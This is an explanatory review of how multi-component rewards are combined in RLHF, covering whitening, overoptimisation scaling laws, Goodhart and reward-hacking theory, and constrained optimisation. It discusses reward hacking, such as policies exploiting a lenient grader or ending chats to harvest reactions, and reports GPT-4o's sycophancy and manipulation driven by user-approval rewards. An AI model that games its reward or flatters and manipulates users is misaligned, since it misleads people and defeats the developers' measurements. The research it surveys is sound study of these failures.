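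Discarding replies can even create a correlation between unrelated components. Suppose two checks are independent, each with a 50% pass rate, and a developer keeps only replies that pass at least one. A third of the remaining replies pass both, a third pass only the first and a third pass only the second. The correlation is now −0.5, because any remaining reply that fails one check must pass the other. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. A developer who measures correlations on filtered replies could see a conflict that the original replies didn't have. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would not create this conflict, because it keeps independent checks independent.

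### Counting shared variation more than once

When two components are positively correlated, adding them counts their shared variation twice. If each has a variance and a weight of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2, compared with 2 for independent components. At a correlation of −0.6, much of the variation cancels and the variance is 0.8.

Correlations among components affect the size of the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so a reply one point above the group average gets an advantage of 0.56 when the correlation is 0.6 and 1.12 when it is −0.6. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps this adjustment but calculates it from correlations alone, so that components with a large scale don't dominate it. On code generation, the method solved between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points more problems than GRPO, averaged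 over four benchmarks. It leaves the relative weights of the components unchanged, so it can't correct an imbalance between them.

Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to correct the balance itself. Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlations between the normalised components before adding them, a step called *whitening*. For two components A₁ and A₂ with weights a and b, the ordinary sum can be rewritten as:

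aA₁ + bA₂ = (a + b)/2 × (A₁ + A₂) + (a − b)/2 × (A₁ − A₂)

If components A₁ and A₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, then A₁ + A₂ has variance 2(1 + ρ) and A₁ − A₂ has variance 2(1 − ρ). The sum and the difference are uncorrelated. Whitening divides the sum by √(1 + ρ) and the difference by √(1 − ρ), so that both have variance 2, as they would if the components were independent.

In one of the team's tool-calling experiments, accuracy had a weight of 1 and correct format had a weight of 0.5, and the average correlation between the two was 0.645. Their ordinary weighted sum is equivalent to a sum of the decorrelated components with weights of about 1.11 and 0.81, so the intended ratio of 2 to 1 becomes about 1.4 to 1.

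Suppose a developer includes two helpfulness models trained on much the same comparisons in the weighted sum. They measure one quality and probably share some errors, so both the quality and the errors get more influence than either weight suggests. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the weights are supposed to mean. If it is, merging the two models or lowering both weights would fix it.

Correctness and clarity may also be correlated, but a user benefits from each. A reply that is both correct and clear should earn full credit for each, even if the two often occur together. Olaleye and colleagues accept this, and say that correlation needs no correction if the weights express the value of the raw rewards. Whitening is appropriate only if each weight should apply to what remains of a component after its overlap with the others is removed. A developer can't tell from a correlation matrix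 which case applies, because two copies of one quality can have the same correlation as two separate benefits.

### When whitening reverses a reward

After whitening, the coefficient on the component with the smaller weight, b, is:

(a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ))

This becomes negative when the correlation ρ is greater than 2ab/(a² + b²), and training then pushes the component down despite its positive weight. The threshold is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and about 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. With equal weights it is 1, which a correlation can't exceed, so the problem never occurs.

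The reversal happens because nearly identical components differ very little, and whitening magnifies that small difference. Because a is larger than b, the difference A₁ − A₂ has a positive coefficient, so the policy can gain by lowering A₂. At a correlation of 0.98, whitening turns weights of 1 and 0.3 into coefficients of 2.94 and −2.01.

Olaleye and colleagues compared WAS-PO with GRPO and GDPO by training a 1.5B model to call tools. They started with accuracy and format as the reward components, then added length, then structure. The components other than accuracy scored zero whenever accuracy did, which created much of the correlation. In the table, "training reward" is the weighted reward averaged over the whole run.

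| Components | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| | Held-out accuracy | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| | Held-out accuracy | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| | Held-out accuracy | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four components, WAS-PO achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs. But it was no more accurate on new prompts, and with four components it was 0.03 less accurate in the two runs the team evaluated. The higher training reward may not come from whitening, because WAS-PO also normalises over the whole batch instead of each prompt's group. The team separated these two changes only in the two-component test, where removing the whitening made little difference.

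The clearest reversal came in mathematics. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another, weighted at 0.3, for a correct answer in the required format. At step 10, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.55. Under WAS-PO, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 by step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards rose to 0.86. The grader treated the last number in a reply as the answer if the required phrase was missing, so the policy could drop the format without losing accuracy.

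In this run, the weights also changed the correlation. As the format reward fell, the correlation dropped to about 0.41 by step 50 and 0.19 by step 500, whereas under GDPO it rose to 1. By step 50 the actual correlation was already too low to cause a reversal, but WAS-PO used a slow-moving average of past batches. That average started at 0.98 and could hardly have fallen below the threshold before step 58, so training kept pushing the format reward down.

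A high correlation did not always do so much damage. In the tool-calling runs with three and four components, the estimated correlation between format and length sometimes reached 1.000, but none of these runs collapsed. Among replies with some accuracy, the length score varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the policy had little to gain by lowering it.

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* provides more encouraging evidence for whitening, which it used to train LongCat-Flash, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan. Its writing tasks combined a learned reward model with rubric and length scores, which is closer to dialogue training than tool calling is. The method gives the whitened components equal weights, so it can't reverse either of two correlated rewards. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the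 model scored 89.0% on creative prompts and 76.1% on hard prompts, compared with 82.5% and 65.8% for GRPO.

Those gains come from the whole method, including its rank-based normalisation. In a test on a smaller model, adding only whitening to GDPO raised the IFEval score from 78.6 to 81.3 and the creative-writing score from 24.0 to 25.2, but lowered the score on hard prompts from 14.0 to 13.8. With the full method, the creative-writing score was 21.5, down from 30.1 before training.

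When two rewards conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do, whitening cannot reverse either one, because the threshold is always positive. It can even keep the component with the smaller weight from falling. In the earlier normal example, with a correlation of −0.6 and weights of 1 and 0.5, whitening changes the shifts from 0.7/β and −0.1/β to about 0.79/β and 0.16/β, so both components rise. Olaleye and colleagues did not test safety rewards or learned reward models, but they advise against whitening a safety reward unless the developer prevents its coefficient from becoming negative.

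## Why does raising an imperfect combined reward eventually lower quality?

Even when every effective weight is right, the combined reward is still only a proxy for quality. Raising it usually improves replies at first, because among ordinary replies, higher-scoring ones tend to be better. If training continues, the evaluation score often levels off and then falls while the combined reward keeps rising.

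### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve with human raters would take a great many comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT work and had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model's score to evaluate the result.

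The team measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. With the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It draws n replies from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both formulas, α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain.

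The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this happens when α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the score there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it happens when α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the score there is βd.

For example, if α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 in reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 0.74, where d is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55. It falls back to zero when d reaches 20.1, at a divergence of about 403. If β were 0.08, the score would peak at 1.25, at a divergence of about 245, so a slightly more robust proxy allows much more training before the gold score starts to fall. In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning.

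Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They also found that a policy with five times as many parameters gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier without changing the gold score at any given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

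Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, true quality then rises by half a point for each extra proxy point, so it never falls as the proxy score increases.

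Their experiments used one reward model at a time and no human raters, so they do not cover combined rewards or mistakes in human judgement.

### Updating the proxy as the policy changes

If unfamiliar replies cause the problem, collecting new judgements on the policy's latest replies should help. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh proxy, should add βd log k to the gold score. In the example above, four rounds would add about 1.02 at the old peak. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

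*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this kind on a policy with 410 million parameters, again using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The best approach was to train each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from its original checkpoint. Policies that continued from the previous round instead often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

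Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updated the proxy with written comments from an "expert", played by a stronger language model. In one task, where Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, training on a proxy that was never updated achieved 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Retraining the proxy regularly on the expert's comments achieved about 80% of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with three times fewer. A proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores was much weaker, and the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps of every update.

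They also asked whether a developer could predict a proxy's robustness before training on it. For each prompt, they calculated the advantages of a group of replies under the proxy and under the expert, then measured the correlation between the two. The reasoning, which resembles Lu and Jiang's covariance law, is that a small update that follows the proxy's advantages should raise the expert's score if the two sets of advantages agree on average.

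The correlation helped to choose between similarly built proxies, since those with a higher correlation usually led to better policies. But it fell during training, and in some later rounds the expert's score declined even though the correlation was still positive. Measuring it reliably also took about a thousand expert judgements. The study covered stories and research plans, with only one or two runs per method, so it is uncertain how well its findings apply to dialogue.

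When a reward has several components, checking a proxy for one of them on the policy's latest replies can be misleading. Suppose a reply succeeds only if it is both polite and correct, and a developer tests the politeness classifier by how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect politeness classifier gives every polite reply the same score, so its AUC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that are polite. As the policy learns politeness, q might rise from 20% to 96%, and the perfect classifier's AUC would fall from 0.90 to 0.52.

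*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) reports this effect in a format checker for mathematics answers. The checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51 during training, although it could still recognise badly formatted answers almost perfectly. Retraining it on overall success would teach it about correctness instead of format, and in a test on electrocardiogram data, this kind of retraining made a component checker worse. The remedy was to test each component on its own failures and keep examples of those failures in the training data, even after the policy had stopped producing them.

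### Training sacrifices what the reward leaves out

Some failures would remain even if every score in the reward were accurate. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system whose reward covers only some of the attributes a person values. The person's utility increases with every attribute, but a limited resource prevents all of them from rising together. Lowering an omitted attribute does not reduce the reward, and it frees resources for the attributes that the reward includes. If training settles at a final state, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum, because otherwise the system could gain reward by lowering it further.

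Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows what happens if the two rewarded attributes stay equal to each other, the two omitted ones do the same, and none can go below zero.

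| Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the rewarded attributes start out neglected. After the peak, the reward keeps rising, but the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains.

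Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall arbitrarily low under two further conditions. Pushing far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. The result holds for any fixed reward of this kind, however well the developer chooses its attributes.

Dialogue does not always fit these assumptions. A weak chatbot can become friendlier and more accurate at once, because its replies are still far from the limit of what a reply can achieve. The theorem also applies to a system that optimises its reward completely, whereas a developer can stop training early. The paper shows that a reward covering only the attributes people currently care about most can keep improving results, provided someone updates it often enough and the system wastes no resources. The developer would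 need to know which attributes matter most at each stage.

Kim and Seo (2024) provide evidence from conversation data in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. They trained a 7B model on the helpful conversations collected by Bai and colleagues, using simple formulas as rewards. Length was the number of words divided by 100, non-repetition was the share of three-word sequences that were unique, and relevance was the similarity between the question and the reply. They multiplied these features together and used a 34B reward model's output as the gold score. The table gives the rank correlation between the proxy and gold scores across checkpoints.

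| Reward | Rank correlation with gold score | Average tokens per reply | Sentences on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 126 | 85.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 76.5% |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 81.6% |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8% |
| Different rewards by question type | 0.99 | 243 | 85.1% |

Training on length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and lowered it afterwards. Adding non-repetition reduced the decline, and adding relevance removed most of it. In the last row, the reward for questions with a constrained answer used similarity to a reference answer instead of length and relevance to the question.

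Even the gold score did not capture every aspect of quality. On another dataset, training directly on the gold reward model raised the share of replies that a judge preferred to a baseline from 23.2% to 44.0%. But the trained model's score on a broad collection of other language tasks, which the preference comparison did not measure, fell from 34.9 to 17.3.

### One inflated score pays for losses in others

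A combined reward can fail even when it includes every important quality. A weighted sum lets a gain in one score make up for a loss in another. This does harm if a score can rise more than the quality it represents, and if raising it makes the reply worse in some other way.

Suppose a chatbot's reward is length in hundreds of words plus relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. A focused answer of 150 words with a relevance of 0.9 scores 2.4, while a rambling answer of 400 words with a relevance of 0.3 scores 4.3, because the extra length more than makes up for the lost relevance. Multiplying the two scores instead gives the focused answer 1.35 and the rambling one 1.20, so the better answer scores higher. But a rambling answer of 500 words with the same relevance would score 1.50 and beat the focused one again. With multiplication, it takes more extra length to offset low relevance, but a long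 enough answer can still do it because length has no upper limit.

Kim and Seo report that multiplying their features worked better than adding them, which fits this explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence because it changed only how the criteria were combined, and it found that high scores on easy criteria had been offsetting low scores on hard ones.

Compensation is sometimes desirable, however. Many users would accept a slightly less polite reply if it were much more accurate, and a weighted sum is supposed to make such trades. Compensation lowers quality when the inflated score no longer reflects a real benefit. Limiting the range of each score limits this harm. For example, a politeness score between 0 and 1 with a weight of 0.2 can make up for a loss of at most 0.2 points in the rest of the sum.

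### Components stop helping at different points

A component's *proxy point* is the value beyond which raising it lowers the evaluation score. If the components reach their proxy points at different times, no single stopping time suits them all.

Suppose a reply's quality depends on two scores, x for detail and y for relevance:

quality = (4x − x²) + (12y − y²)

Quality is highest, at 40, when detail is x = 2 and relevance is y = 6. If training raises both scores at the same rate, quality peaks at only 32, when both equal 4. The replies are then too detailed but not relevant enough. Stopping earlier would lose useful relevance, and continuing would add more unwanted detail.

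The argument assumes that each component has a point where more becomes harmful, and that training cannot hold one component constant while raising the other. In this formula the best value of x doesn't depend on y, but in real dialogue it might, since a very relevant reply may have room for more detail before it becomes tiresome. A developer would then have to search for the best combination of values instead of testing one component at a time. Researchers who trained a small model on conversations from the DailyDialog dataset have searched for such combinations.

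A peak in the gold score during training does not prove that the rewarded component has become harmful, because other qualities change at the same time. When Kim and Seo rewarded only length, replies seemed to become too long. But with relevance also in the reward, the gold score mostly kept rising, even though the trained model still averaged 305 tokens per reply, more than twice the original length. Much of the apparent harm from length had therefore come from irrelevant material.

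### Rare, extreme errors get past the KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from a faulty reward by keeping the policy close to the reference model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that the penalty can fail if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

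Suppose the reference model produces replies with an error above t with probability 1/t², and a new policy produces them with probability 1/t. These replies alone contribute at least t × 1/t = 1 point to the policy's average reward, whatever the value of t. If the policy changes nothing else, the KL divergence depends only on the two probabilities:

| Error threshold t | Share under reference model | Share under new policy | KL divergence |
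|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.0008 |

The policy can thus gain a point of average reward with almost no penalty by very rarely writing a reply with an enormous score. Nearly all its other replies stay the same, so true quality hardly improves. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by one point requires a divergence of at least 0.5.

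Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit if the error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which independent normal noise slowed progress but did not reverse it.

A weighted sum is vulnerable if even one component has heavy-tailed errors, because averaging it with other scores doesn't remove the extremes. A bounded score prevents the problem. GRPO also limits the influence of an extreme reply by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so no reply in a group of 16 can have an advantage above 3.75. The theorem doesn't cover this normalization.

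In practice, heavy tails may not be the main cause of overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of replies would have produced a divergence of about 13, while adding only about 0.02 points of reward. They caution that their theorem proves harmful policies exist, not that training will find them.

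Light tails alone do not make a reward safe. The reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds for real reward models. For example, if a reward model overrates flattery, and flattery makes advice worse, its errors will be largest where quality is low.

### When is a proxy impossible to exploit?

It would be useful to know in advance which proxies can never mislead training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if no increase in its average value can lower the true reward. In symbols, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

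proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any fixed set of rooms from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy is unhackable because it rises only when the robot cleans more rooms, and any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy becomes hackable. Switching from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5. The rooms act like components in a weighted sum, and only the weights are wrong.

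Even the safe version is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the kitchen 90% of the time and nothing otherwise gives an average proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.8. Always cleaning only the attic raises the proxy to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless.

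The same reasoning applies to a language model, which chooses its replies at random. Suppose the helpfulness and safety scores are both perfect and should be weighted 3 and 1, but a developer weights them 2 and 1. A policy that averages 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety has a combined reward of 2 and a true quality of 3. A second policy that averages 0 on helpfulness and 2.5 on safety has a combined reward of 2.5 and a true quality of 2.5. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the combined reward but lowers quality, solely because the weights are wrong.

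Training on slightly wrong weights won't necessarily make replies worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since one badly ordered pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, and training may never come near that pair. But their result rules out a guarantee based on the reward alone, so safety has to come from limiting which policies are available or how far training goes.

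### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

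The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which probably made the problem worse.

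A new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal P and the new signal T each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The correlation between the combined reward and the primary signal is then:

correlation(P + T, P) = (1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

Before a new signal is added, the correlation between the combined reward and the original reward is 1. Adding an uncorrelated signal with equal weight lowers it to 0.71, and adding one that correlates at −0.3 with the original lowers it to 0.59. If the uncorrelated signal has a weight of only 0.25, the correlation is still 0.97.

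An average correlation can hide what happens on particular prompts. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan, and the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points higher. If both signals have a weight of 1, the flattering reply wins by 0.3 points. If the thumbs signal's weight is reduced to 0.25, the honest reply wins by 0.3. Whether the primary signal keeps sycophancy in check would therefore depend on the weight given to the thumbs signal.

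These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI published no weights or correlations and did not explain what its primary signal measured. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and did not report tests that removed one change at a time. Memory may also have contributed, since the company had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. The account is consistent with the idea that gains in approval offset losses in honesty, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the change came from the thumbs signal.

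The company did not find the problem in its tests before release. Its offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers.

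An A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to different users and compares the results, also looked positive. OpenAI's A/B tests tracked thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, which overlap with the signal that the update had added to training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises both the training reward and the test result, so the test isn't an independent evaluation score. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block future releases even when A/B tests looked good.

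### Training on user approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment on the effect of weighting user approval. Researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "Love Reaction" on a reply. They compared a baseline chatbot with two versions, one that gave this score a moderate weight and one that gave it a high weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

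Raising the reward model's weight increased Love Reactions, especially in emotional conversations such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model's scores before release had predicted the direction of these changes. The version with the highest weight would have looked best on reactions alone, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers treated this as a sign of overoptimisation, which may have happened because users often leave a positive reaction when saying goodbye.

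Existing sycophancy tests may also miss harm from this kind of training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) ran two standard sycophancy tests on its models and found that training on user feedback barely changed the results. One test asks for feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, sometimes adding that the user likes it or wrote it, and checks whether the feedback becomes more positive. A test that relies on such short comments can easily miss manipulation that appears only with certain users or in certain conversations.

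*Position* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of preference labels that reward affirmation. Models may learn to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing because both earn approval in a short exchange. The paper cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' increasingly delusional beliefs when a reality check would have helped more. It supports its argument about incentives with individual cases, so it doesn't establish how often training on preferences has this effect.

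Evidence from open models suggests that sycophancy often begins before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, model families with public checkpoints from each stage of training. Sycophancy arose mainly in the earlier stages, while the models learned to predict text and imitate example conversations. This is compatible with what happened to GPT-4o, since a model may already tend to agree with users before reinforcement learning, and the combined reward then determines whether that tendency weakens or grows. The three open families may not have used live approval ratings like those in ChatGPT, so these results provide little evidence about that particular signal.

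A reward can have this side effect even if it doesn't measure approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models that were trained to sound warmer and then tested on questions with known answers. Their error rate rose by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief. A developer who adds a warmth component should therefore measure accuracy separately, including on prompts where the user is wrong.

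## What happened when a small dialogue model was trained on two weighted rewards?

If each component reward has its own proxy point, training could in principle raise each one to that point and hold it there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this on a small dialogue model in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their best methods beat a fixed weighted sum on an evaluation score they built themselves, but that score is weak evidence of whether people would prefer the replies.

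### The task and its scores

The team trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of transcripts of everyday conversations. The model received a snippet of five utterances and had to write the next one. There were about 35,000 examples for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already used this task with the same two reward components:

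- METEOR compares the reply with what the person in the transcript actually said next, and gives credit for shared words, synonyms and similar phrasing.
- The intent score comes from a classifier that sorts utterances into types, such as giving information or asking a question. It is 1 if the reply has the same type as the person's utterance and 0 otherwise.

Neither reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, and neither directly measures whether a reply is good. A sensible reply that takes the conversation in a different direction can score badly on both.

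The team tried ten settings for the fixed weighted sum and kept the best, which gave METEOR a weight of 0.5 and intent a weight of 1.0. With these weights, intent probably had more than twice the influence of METEOR, because an all-or-nothing score like intent tends to vary more from reply to reply. The 2022 paper had used 0.25 and 0.75 for the same algorithm, PPO.

The evaluation score combined six other automatic metrics:

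evaluation score = ½ × (average of three lexical metrics) + ½ × (average of three diversity metrics)

The lexical metrics (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) measure how many word sequences a reply shares with the transcript. Two of the three diversity metrics measure the variety of three-word sequences, and the third is the length of the longest reply. The team rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 before averaging.

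Moskovitz and colleagues say they wanted an evaluation score that would show overoptimisation of both METEOR and intent, and were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test only whether aiming for proxy points helps once they exist, not whether they occur in dialogue more generally.

The choice of metrics may also explain why the evaluation score fell. METEOR and the lexical metrics all measure similarity to the same transcript, so they should mostly rise together. But if the policy raises METEOR by repeating a few common phrases, the diversity half of the score will fall. The paper doesn't report how much each half contributed to the decline.

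### Locating the proxy points

To find each component's separate proxy point, the team trained the policy on that component alone, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds. They plotted the evaluation score against the component's value during training. For both components, the score rose and then fell, and the team took the component's value at the peak as its proxy point.

They then looked for a joint proxy point, the pair of METEOR and intent values with the highest evaluation score. In each of ten training runs, they measured the evaluation score 20 times, along with the METEOR and intent values. They fitted a smooth surface to these measurements, with the evaluation score as height, and took its highest point, which was at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48.

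No run had reached that peak. The team fitted the surface, a polynomial of degree 10 in two variables, to about 200 measurements. Such a polynomial has 66 coefficients if every term is included. The measurements lay along ten training paths instead of covering the map evenly. A polynomial this flexible can produce false peaks where data are sparse, so the team hid the parts of the surface with too few nearby measurements. They describe this approach as purely heuristic. However, the highest point stayed in the same region of the map when they used only five measurements per run.

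### Why the joint and separate points differ

The joint proxy point differed from the combination of the two separate proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the two rewards. When training raises METEOR, intent changes too, so the peak on the METEOR graph reflects both changes.

A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose quality depends on two components, x and y, which both start at 0:

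quality = (4x − x²) + (4y − y²)

The best combination is x = 2 and y = 2, with a quality of 8. Suppose training deliberately raises only x, but y moves with it.

| Change in y for each point of x | Value of x when quality peaks | Quality at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If y rises with x, the improvement in y hides some of the harm from too much x, and the separate proxy point is too high. If y falls as x rises, quality peaks at a lower x, and the separate proxy point is too low. The joint proxy point stays at 2 and 2 because it depends on the quality formula, not on how the components move during training.

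However, a difference between the joint and separate points doesn't prove that correlation caused it. Suppose quality also includes the term xy, so that each component is worth more when the other is high. If y stays at 0, training on x still peaks at x = 2, but the best combination is now x = 4 and y = 4, even though the components don't move together. Errors in the fitted surface could also create a difference.

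Moskovitz and colleagues state in their abstract that correlation significantly affects where proxy points lie, but they never varied the correlation or reported its size. A direct test would compare pairs of components with different correlations while keeping the evaluation score the same.

### Turning the proxy points into targets

Ordinary RLHF raises the combined reward while a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. The constrained method that did best in this study reverses the two roles. Staying close to the reference model becomes the goal, and the proxy points become conditions:

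maximise −KL, subject to average METEOR = 0.23 and average intent = 0.48

Without the conditions, the best policy would be the reference model itself. The conditions make the best policy differ from the reference model, but only as much as is needed to satisfy them.

A standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the conditions in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = −KL + ξ₁ × (average METEOR − 0.23) + ξ₂ × (average intent − 0.48)

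Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are Lagrange multipliers. Training alternates between two kinds of update. The policy changes so as to raise L, and the multipliers change so as to lower it. For intent, lowering L means:

new ξ₂ = old ξ₂ + step size × (0.48 − average intent)

Suppose both multipliers are 0.30, the step size is 5, and the policy averages 0.24 on METEOR and 0.40 on intent. Intent is 0.08 below its target, so its multiplier rises to 0.70. METEOR is 0.01 above its target, so its multiplier falls to 0.25. In the next policy update, the reward for each reply is 0.25 × METEOR + 0.70 × intent, minus the KL penalty. The multipliers act as weights that keep changing, and the weight rises fastest for the component furthest below its target.

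If the condition is an exact target, a multiplier can also become negative when its component stays above that target, and training then pushes the component down. If the condition is a minimum, the multiplier stops at zero, and nothing prevents the component from rising past its proxy point while training improves the other component.

The basic method was unstable, so the team made several changes. They limited the multipliers to between −1 and 1 for exact targets and between 0 and 1 for minimums. They then combined the advantages of METEOR, intent and closeness to the reference model as follows:

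A = (2 − m₁ − m₂) × A(closeness) + m₁ × A(METEOR) + m₂ × A(intent)

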